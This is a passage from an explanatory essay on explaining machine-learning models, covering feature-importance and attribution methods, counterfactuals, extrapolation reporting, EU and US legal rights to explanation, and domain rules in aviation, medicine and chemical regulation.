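One remedy is to replace a feature only with values that are plausible given the others. Another is to retrain the model without the feature, or with the feature shuffled, and measure the loss of accuracy. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, these approaches ranked the features in roughly the same way. On real bicycle rental data, temperature seemed important when they shuffled it and reused the same forest, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest after shuffling.

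Retraining without a feature produces a different function, so the resulting importance doesn't describe the original one. It can also make important features look unimportant. If a hospital removes either thermometer's reading and retrains, the model loses no accuracy because the other reading is the same, so both readings get an importance of zero. Removing both would leave the model with no information about temperature. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated features in pairs as well as singly, which would reveal that temperature matters.

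*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to generate plausible replacements. The method converts each feature's values to ranks and the ranks to points on a normal curve, then predicts each feature from the others. It shuffles only the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions and converts the results to the original units. Each feature therefore stays within its observed range. If the dependence between the features follows a model called a Gaussian copula, the altered records have the same distribution as the real ones. For the two thermometers, the prediction errors are all zero, so shuffling them changes nothing and both readings again get an importance of zero.

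### Accumulated local effects

A plot of the average output among records with a given x₁ would also avoid impossible inputs, but it mixes the effects of correlated features. If the model is x₁ + x₂² and the two features are nearly equal, the plot for x₁ shows roughly x₁ + x₁². *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) solves this with accumulated local effects, which use small differences in the output instead of averages of the output.

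The method divides the range of a feature into intervals. For each record in an interval, it runs the model twice, with the feature moved to the interval's upper end and then to its lower end, and with all other features unchanged. It averages the differences

f(upper end, other features) − f(lower end, other features)

within each interval, and adds up the averages from left to right. Because each difference compares a record with itself, the effects of the other features largely cancel out. No feature moves by more than the width of one interval.

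Apley tested the method on 200 points close to the line x₂ = x₁, where the true relation was x₁ + x₂². For a decision tree with 100 leaves, the partial dependence plot was far too high at small x₁, because it included the tree's outputs for small x₁ and large x₂, where there were no data. The accumulated effects stayed close to the true effects, a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂. For neural networks trained on 50 noisy versions of the data, the accumulated effects were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence plots were almost useless. The method is also faster because it runs the model twice per record, compared with 50 times for a partial dependence plot at 50 values.

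Apley describes the method as requiring no extrapolation, but Borgonovo and colleagues include it among those that still extrapolate. The thermometers show how both descriptions can be reasonable. Moving one reading to the end of its interval leaves the line x₁ = x₂, if only slightly, and the accumulated effects of f′ are 6x₁ and −5x₂, exactly as in the partial dependence plots. But suppose a third model is

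x₁ + 10·ReLU(|x₁ − x₂| − 0.5),

which equals x₁ until the readings differ by more than 0.5. With intervals 0.1 wide, the accumulated effects are x₁ for the first thermometer and zero for the second. They ignore what happens when the readings are far apart, whereas a partial dependence plot would include it.

Ignoring the function's behaviour far from the data is an advantage when describing ordinary cases, but an engineer can't use the plot to learn what happens when a thermometer fails. Borgonovo and colleagues build importance scores on the method, as does *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025). Scores based on such small steps also leave out behaviour far from the data.

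### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if one feature changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods can be no better than guessing at this. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over a chosen baseline. The baseline can be the training data, as in SHAP, or a single reference input, such as a black image. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

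Integrated gradients is another method with both properties. For a reference input b, the share of feature j at x is

(xⱼ − bⱼ) · average slope of the model in feature j along the straight line from b to x.

With one feature, the share always equals the output at x minus the output at the reference b. The small network from the first section outputs 1 at x = −1 and 0 at x = 0. With 0 as the reference, the share at x = −1 is positive, but raising x slightly lowers the output. With 1 as the reference, where the output is also 1, the share is zero, even though the output near x = −1 falls by 1 per unit increase in x.

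The general proof extends this idea to any behaviour of the model near the query, such as rising or falling, and any value φ for the share. One can keep the model unchanged near the query and change its outputs further away until its average over the baseline equals its output at the query minus φ. By completeness, the share is then φ. A model that rises near the query can therefore have the same share as one that falls there. Linearity extends the argument to many features, by using models that depend on only one of them.

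Any rule for reading the attribution gives the same answer for both models. If the rule is right about the rising model with probability p, it is right about the falling one with probability at most 1 − p, so a coin toss does as well across the two. The theorem holds for any model class that can bend in this way, including ordinary ReLU networks, provided the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood of the query. A single training example sufficiently different from the query meets this condition on the baseline.

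This is a worst case, and trained models may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues also considered random models of the form axⁿ − x, and proved that under certain conditions the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. These results are good evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived models.

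Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe without further assumptions about the model.

They recommend running the model directly on the changes of interest. Twenty runs with slightly different values of a feature show how the output changes at those values. The same approach can produce the counterfactual statements that people may be entitled to about their own cases. The gradient is also reliable for a small enough change.

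*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. In the thermometer example, the pair of readings gets a share of 1 at (1, 1) for both models and both kinds of Shapley value. Grouping the readings removes the disagreement but gives no warning about the failure of one thermometer.

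### Proving which features are sufficient

Logic-based explanations give a proof instead of a numerical share for each feature. A set of features is a sufficient reason for a decision if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other features take within a stated domain. Such an explanation is also a certificate about the model, and the domain specifies which inputs it covers.

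In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019), Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva showed how to compute such reasons for neural networks. The method starts with every feature fixed and tries releasing them one at a time. After each release, a solver of the kind used in formal verification searches for an input that changes the decision. If the solver finds one, the method fixes the feature again. Otherwise, the feature stays free. At the end, none of the features still fixed can be released without losing the guarantee.

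Suppose the hospital's system raises an alarm whenever the model's output is above 0, and the current readings are (1, 1). The sufficient reasons depend on the domain:

| Domain | Minimal sufficient reasons for f | Minimal sufficient reasons for f′ |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that agree, as in the data | Either reading alone | Either reading alone |
| Each reading anywhere in [−1, 1] | First reading | First reading |
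| Each reading anywhere in [−2, 2] | First reading | Both readings |

With the first reading fixed at 1, f′ outputs 6 − 5x₂. This is at least 1 if x₂ cannot exceed 1, but it can fall to −4 if x₂ can reach 2. The top row has the same drawback as conditional Shapley values, since it allows the second reading to count as a reason for f's output even though f ignores that reading.

The choice of domain therefore matters as much here as in the argument over Shapley values, but readers can see it and dispute it. If the domain is wide, it includes impossible inputs and the explanation may have to include nearly every feature, while a narrower domain gives shorter explanations that hold in fewer circumstances. Restricting the domain to realistic inputs is as hard as in other formal verification, and the computation has the same limits, with up to one proof needed per feature. Even a complete proof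 shows only why the alarm sounds and doesn't establish that the patient is ill.

### Whether explanations can replace other tests

In their 2026 preprint, Shakhovska and colleagues make the stronger claim that no certificate based on a model's predictions can establish that the model is trustworthy, and that its explanations must also be certified. They use "predictions" to mean the joint distribution of inputs, true outcomes and model outputs in the data used for certification. Accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage depend only on this distribution.

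Their separation theorem states that two models can match on every such measure while their sensitivities to the features differ and one is much less accurate in use. The proof adds a feature v that is zero throughout the certification data. One model gives a score s, and the other gives s + W·v, where W is a large weight. The two scores are identical when v is zero, but in use v is sometimes 1, which changes the second model's answers. In a simulation, the models made identical predictions on the certification data, but the second model's accuracy fell from 82% to 41% as v became active.

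The theorem is correct, and it rests on the point from the first section that data cannot distinguish functions that differ only where there are no data. The functions f and f′ are another such pair, with x₁ − x₂ in the role of v. Shakhovska and colleagues call their construction an "existence witness" and do not claim that deployed models typically contain such a feature, but they give realistic counterparts, such as a sensor channel inactive under normal conditions. They also prove a version in which v varies slightly in the certification data, so that the prediction-based measures differ a little.

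Contrary to their conclusion, detecting the difference does not require access to the model's internals. Anyone who can run the second model with v set to 1 will see its output change by W. Their definition excludes this test because the certification data contain no such input. They say that the theorem rules out certifying closed models against this kind of failure before deployment, but testers can usually run a closed model on inputs they invent. Access to the weights is still useful when the harmful input is a rare combination of many features, since testers may never think to try it.

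Many explanation methods would also miss the problem. If v is zero in every record, shuffling it changes nothing, and SHAP values based on those records are zero for v in both models. The gradient reveals the problem because it measures how the output changes as v moves away from zero. An explanation can therefore expose this failure only if it depends on the model's behaviour outside the data, a dependence that Frye and colleagues object to.

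Even the gradient does not show which model is better. Shakhovska and colleagues measure the "fidelity" of an explanation by how closely the model's sensitivities match those of the first model, which they chose as the reference. The second model's gradient still describes the second model correctly. If v affected the outcome when the models were used, the second model could be the accurate one, and the first would fail because it ignores v.

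Their experiments with real data have the same ambiguity. When they reduced the training set for the Telegram classifier from 4,000 messages to 300, conformal coverage was still 91%, but the distance between the model's attributions and the reference rose from 0.13 to 0.33. Because the classifier is linear, its attributions were exact in both cases, so the distance rose because the model trained on the smaller sample had different weights.

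## What affected people, operators and regulators need to know

The people who deal with a model want different things from an explanation. A person refused credit wants to know why, and what would have changed the result. A doctor wants to know whether a patient resembles those in the training data. A company that runs the model needs to know when to stop relying on it, and a regulator needs evidence that covers every case where the company will use it.

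Mittelstadt mentions a definition under which a model is interpretable if a well-informed person can consistently predict its outputs. A person has functional understanding of a model if they can do this for a stated set of inputs, whether or not they know how the model works internally. The applicant needs this understanding for her own record and altered versions of that record. The regulator needs it for the operating domain, which is all the inputs and conditions for which the maker declares the system fit for use.

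In the table, x is one person's record, f(x) is the score, t is the score needed for approval and D is the operating domain.

| Need | Formal requirement | Method that can meet it | What stays unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant: why was I refused? | Features whose current values keep f below t, whatever the others are within a stated set | Proof of sufficient reasons | Whether f is right about this person |
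| Applicant: what would change the result? | An achievable input x′ close to x with f(x′) ≥ t | Counterfactual search, checked by running f | Whether the change makes repayment more likely, and whether the lender will keep f |
| Clinician: is this patient unlike the training cases? | Whether x is outside the training range, and in which features | Range, hull or distance test | Whether f is wrong for this patient |
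| Operator: when should we not use it? | A domain D with acceptable error inside it, and a test of each query | Labelled tests, input checks, abstention | Conditions that the system does not measure |
| Regulator: does it work throughout D? | A specification that f meets for every x in D, and a limit on the error rate | Formal proof, independent labelled tests | Correctness in parts of D without labelled cases |

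An operator can combine these methods. Suppose the operator of the small network declares D = [0, 1.2] and refuses all other queries. On D, f lies between 0 and 1.3, so no output above 1.3 can reach a user. Someone who knows that the true function g is x² can also show that the error on D is at most 0.14, which occurs at x = 1.2. An operating domain can therefore extend past the training range, which ends at 1, but the operator must know something about g to justify this.

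People ask for more than reasons. Mittelstadt cites guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute that distinguishes six kinds of explanation. A rationale gives the reasons for one decision, and the other five cover responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and social impact. A notice that the training data contained nobody like the applicant is a data explanation, so it cannot replace a rationale.

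### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2018 as a way to explain automated decisions without disclosing the model. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement for a record x and a desired output y′, a program looks for the input x′ that minimises

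λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

and raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Here d measures how much the record has to change. Wachter and colleagues add up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by the feature's typical spread, which favours explanations that change only a few features.

The search can return a point outside the training range. Suppose the small network scores loan applicants, x is their net savings in units of €10,000, and the bank approves anyone with a score of at least 1. The training data contain net savings from 0 to €10,000. An applicant with a debt of €2,000 has x = −0.2 and a score of 0.2. The score reaches 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1. The search returns x = −1 because it is closer, so the explanation she receives is that she would have got the loan if she had owed €10,000.

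This statement about f is true, and running the model once at x = −1 confirms it. The stronger claim, that no smaller change would have been enough, covers infinitely many inputs, so it needs a mathematical proof. Here the proof follows from the formula, because f is below 1 everywhere between −1 and 1. A verifier could prove this kind of claim for a larger network.

The explanation is absurd as advice. In 2019, Thibault Laugel and colleagues proposed a test for such cases in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without leaving the region where the model gives the desired decision. In this example, x = −1 fails because no training example lies in the approved region on that side. x = 1 passes because it is itself a training example, but x = 3 also passes because f stays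 above 1 all the way from 1 to 3. The test rules out counterfactuals in isolated regions that no data support, but it can still accept counterfactuals outside the training range.

Whether the bank should remove implausible counterfactuals depends on what the applicant wants to do. If she wants to qualify next year, the bank should consider only changes that she can make and that the data support. If she wants to contest the refusal, a counterfactual in which more debt would have led to approval is more useful to her, because a model that rewards debt is probably faulty. A bank that reports only plausible counterfactuals would hide this fault.

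Even a plausible counterfactual can become outdated. The applicant may need a year to save the money, and by then the bank may have replaced f. The old model would have approved her with savings of €10,000, but the new one might not.

### A proposal to report extrapolation

In *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) argue that people also have a right to know when a model has extrapolated. They propose that every decision by an AI system come with a statement of whether the query was outside the convex hull of the training data and, if so, how far outside and in which features. They suggest adding this requirement to Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, then a draft.

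*Clueless AI* (Cao and Yousefzadeh, 2022) gives the example of a young, well-educated immigrant who applies for a car loan when nobody in the model's training data has that combination of features. The paper proposes that a loan officer review the model's decision. This follows ordinary professional practice, in which a nurse who meets a patient with unfamiliar features calls a physician, and a physician may refer a difficult case to a committee.

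Yousefzadeh and Cao's main example is Anong, their name for the 55-year-old Thai executive from the census data whose nearest points in the hull appeared earlier. One of those points is a 26-year-old clerical worker they call Malee, who would look like an entirely different candidate to a personnel department. Anong's income was in the lower of the dataset's two brackets, despite her education and managerial job. Yousefzadeh and Cao do not report what any model predicted for her, so the case shows that the data around her are thin but not that a model would get her income wrong.

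The features in which Anong differs from her nearest point depend on which categories may change when that point is calculated. The comparison with Malee gives a gap of 29 years in age. If both country and citizenship may vary, the nearest point is a group of single white women of about Anong's age, and the report would show a difference in origin and almost none in age. A regulator who required such reports would have to specify which features the calculation may change.

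Yousefzadeh and Cao give clinicians the example of Bob, the veteran with very high creatinine. He is 59 and underweight, with a body mass index of 15.6. His estimated kidney filtration rate is 5, and a rate below 60 indicates kidney disease. The nearest point to him in the hull has a body mass index of 19.9 and a filtration rate of 88. They want the system to report such gaps to the physician, whether or not its prediction is correct.

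The figure of 88 in this report belongs to the closest weighted average of earlier records. A physician could easily take it to mean that the training data lack patients with failing kidneys, but the hull test does not show that. The more than 800,000 records may well include some such patients whose other features differ from Bob's. A second column with the smallest and largest training value of each feature would prevent this misunderstanding.

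Privacy limits what the system can disclose. Yousefzadeh and Cao suggest telling a patient that the model extrapolated and in which features, such as age and body mass index, without showing the closest training records. One of Anong's nearest points was an average of only two people's records, so publishing it could reveal a good deal about both. Auditors who are not allowed to see the training data could use an approximation of its hull instead.

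Yousefzadeh and Cao do not want to ban extrapolation, because it can lead to good decisions and no general rule separates acceptable cases from unacceptable ones. Experts in the subject have to judge each case. They answer critics who ask for evidence that extrapolation is harmful by pointing out that governments publish their spending without anyone first showing that it is corrupt. The comparison is reasonable for experts, who can examine a flagged case much as an auditor examines an expense. It is weaker for the person affected, who usually has no way to find out whether the model was right.

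### Two objections

A system that reports every extrapolation may report almost every case. The hull test flags nearly all inputs with more than about 100 features, and a warning on every decision carries no information. Yousefzadeh and Cao respond that many applications use between 10 and 50 features, where extrapolation is neither rare nor universal. Their three datasets fit this pattern, but in two of them about half the test cases were outside the hull, which is still a lot for people to review.

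Whether reviewing flagged cases is worthwhile depends on how much more often the model errs on them than on the rest. Suppose 52 of every 100 applicants are flagged, and the model is wrong about 20% of those and 15% of the others. Reviewers would read 52 files to find about 10 errors, and about 7 more would remain in the 48 unreviewed files. If the error rates were 30% and 4%, reviewing the same number of files would find about 16 errors and leave about 2. A developer with labelled test cases can measure these rates before choosing a threshold, and could limit warnings to distances from the training data at which errors become more common.

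The other objection is that a flag doesn't explain the decision. Suppose a bank tells Anong that she is outside the training data. She still doesn't know which of her features led to the refusal or what would have changed it. The hull calculation doesn't involve f, so two banks with the same data would send her the same report even if they made opposite decisions. Yousefzadeh and Cao acknowledge that extrapolation is only one piece of an explanation. The report could still help her contest the refusal, since she could ask what the bank knows about applicants like her.

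Referral can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. Members of small groups are more likely to be outside the training data, so they would wait for human review more often than others. If reviewers are slow or tend to refuse unfamiliar cases, being flagged could itself put these people at a disadvantage.

### The GDPR and the right to an explanation

The strongest right to an explanation in Europe comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is permitted on the basis of a contract or consent, the person may demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

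The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. The assessor told her little more than that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

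An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman who had been scored should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice held that a person affected by an automated decision has a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the national court could find it enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

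This last point makes counterfactual explanations legally important, but it concerns only what the model would have returned. Taken literally, the statement about the €10,000 debt would correctly describe such a change. The judgment's requirements for explanations do not distinguish between changes inside and outside the training range.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). National law may not protect such secrets through a general rule that denies access.

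The GDPR does not expressly require a company to disclose that its model is extrapolating. An applicant could argue that the lack of similar people in the training data is relevant to contesting a decision, and the Court describes the right as covering all relevant information about the procedure. But the Court requires companies to explain how they used the person's own data, and requiring them to compare it with the model's training data would extend that duty.

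These rules may change. The European Commission proposed a reform of the GDPR in November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The campaign network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the proposed changes to Article 22. According to a legal note published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, Parliament has not yet adopted its position, and the existing rules remain fully in force until the institutions agree on a final text.

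### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give instructions for use to the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups, specifications for the input data and relevant information about the training data.

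A provider could meet these duties by giving operators a general statement of the limits of use, such as "not tested on patients under 18". The system wouldn't have to check each patient against those limits, as Yousefzadeh and Cao's clause would have required. Article 13 as adopted contains no such clause, and the European Union's AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the article unchanged.

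Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives affected people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not mention the training data. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions in which a human took part.

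The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date of application stayed in August 2026. On a literal reading, people therefore already have this right. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are also postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

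Under the amended transition rule, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank that keeps an old scoring model unchanged might never come under Article 13 or 86, although the GDPR would still apply.

For regulated products, the Omnibus also lets the Commission limit duties such as those in Article 13 where other EU product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027, so the instructions a hospital will receive with a diagnostic system are not yet settled.

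### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just tell her that she failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the rule adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

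The commentary also describes how a lender can select the reasons from a scoring system. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of credit history and 30 for income, while applicants who barely passed average 35 and 40. The shortfalls are 25 and 10, so credit history comes first. Another permitted method uses the average for all applicants. If those averages are 37 and 60, the shortfalls are 27 and 30, so income comes first. The reasons therefore depend on the comparison group, much as an attribution depends on its baseline.

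For a scorecard that adds up points, the calculation needs no artificial inputs. For a complex model, lenders may use attributions such as SHAP values, which have the weaknesses described in the previous section. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. Regulation B itself requires specific reasons, so the requirement does not depend on the Bureau's guidance.

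Regulation B does not require a lender that scores applicants with a model to report that the model extrapolated. But if a lender automatically refuses everyone whose record is too unlike its data, that unlikeness is the actual reason for the refusal, and the notice would probably have to disclose it in some specific form.

### Aviation

Product regulators usually begin with the operating domain rather than individual decisions. The AI Act has a related idea in its definition of "intended purpose", which includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider states (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The idea is more developed in aviation, medicine and chemical safety.

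In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning systems that assist pilots and other staff or work in a team with them. EASA asks applicants to define an operational design domain, which lists the conditions under which the learned component should work, with their ranges. Applicants must then show that the training and test data cover this domain. In operation, the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain, and the crew should have procedures for when they don't. This monitoring is close to the report that Yousefzadeh and Cao want, but it compares inputs with a domain that engineers have declared and justified, instead of with the hull of the data they collected.

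Covering such a domain with data is difficult. Ten parameters, such as altitude, visibility and the angle of the sun, with five levels each, give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Engineers cannot test every combination enough times to measure an error rate. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure must also typically be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this from operation alone with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

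Proofs can reduce the number of tests needed. In a project published in 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how formal verification could support approval, using a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical component. The specification for a camera-based system would also have to describe which images each combination of altitude, visibility and sunlight can produce.

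### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for stated indications, which describe the patients and the purpose. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina without a specialist's review. The indication covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. In a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the software correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those without it.

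These figures are evidence about correctness, because doctors established the patients' true condition independently. But like coverage guarantees, they are averages, so they do not give an error rate for a particular patient or subgroup.

The FDA also warned against using IDx-DR on pregnant women, in whom retinopathy can progress very quickly. A photograph of a pregnant patient's retina may look just like the training images, so no test of the image could detect that she is outside the domain. Automatic warnings can compare only the features that the system receives, so the clinic has to ask patients whether they are pregnant.

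In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that labels for AI-enabled devices describe the data used, the performance in relevant subgroups and the known limitations. The label limits what the manufacturer can claim, but US law generally lets doctors use an authorised device on patients the label does not cover. A hospital that used an adult model on infants would need its own justification, because the tests behind the authorisation would not provide one.

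### Chemical toxicity

The clearest legal treatment of extrapolation comes from chemistry. Models called QSARs predict a substance's toxicity or other properties from its molecular structure and can make animal tests unnecessary. In 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for using these models in regulation. A model should have a defined quantity to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of its performance and, if possible, a mechanistic explanation.

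Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company may submit a QSAR prediction in place of a test only if it meets several requirements. Among them, the company must show that the substance falls within the model's applicability domain and provide adequate documentation. This rule goes further than Yousefzadeh and Cao's proposal, because a warning alone does not allow a prediction outside the domain to replace the test.

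Someone still has to choose how to measure the domain. Chemists use feature ranges, distances and densities, as well as lists of the molecular fragments that occur in the training data. For linear models, they often use leverage, which for one feature is

h(x) = 1/n + (x − m)² / S,

where n is the number of training points, m is their mean and S is the sum of their squared distances from it. A common rule flags a query if h is above 3(k + 1)/n, where k is the number of features. For the training inputs 0, 0.5 and 1, the threshold is 2 and h(3) is about 12.8, so the rule flags the query at 3. It does not flag a query at 1.3, where h is about 1.6, although this is outside the training range.

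Leverage, h, is useful when the true relation is a straight line, because noise of standard deviation σ in the data then gives the fitted value a variance of σ²h. It does not measure errors caused by curvature in the true relation.

In chemistry, too, Robert Sheridan and colleagues at the drug company Merck reported in 2004 that predictions were more accurate for molecules similar to those in the training set. This makes sense if similar molecules usually have similar effects, which is a smoothness assumption about g. But at "activity cliffs", where a small change in a molecule's structure greatly changes its effect, a prediction can be badly wrong even for a molecule close to the training data.

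### How people use reasons and warnings

A true explanation helps little if people misread or ignore it. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments, published in 2021, in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. People who saw a formula with few features were better at predicting what the model would output. But seeing the formula made people less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, seemingly because they had too much information to process. Some of these mistakes involved unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

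Medical professionals have similar difficulties. In a 2023 randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions. The explanations were heatmaps marking the parts of a chest X-ray the model had relied on.

| Help given | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without help |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
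| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The researchers had deliberately given the biased model faults, such as a tendency to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The heatmaps should have helped clinicians notice these faults, but the gain of about two points was not statistically significant. Clinicians may behave differently with real patients than with written cases. Still, the study is good evidence against relying on explanations to protect patients from a faulty model.

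Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

A warning that a case is outside the training data gives people a reason to doubt the output, but they may stop reading such warnings. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Some of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right. If a hospital flagged half its patients as unlike the training data, its doctors would probably dismiss many of the flags.

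The content of a warning also matters. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a system that deferred to people on some wildlife photographs. People judged those photographs more accurately when they were told that the system had deferred but were not shown its prediction. If the same holds in hospitals, a physician should examine Bob before seeing the model's score. A rule that only attaches a warning to the score, as Yousefzadeh and Cao propose, would not ensure this.
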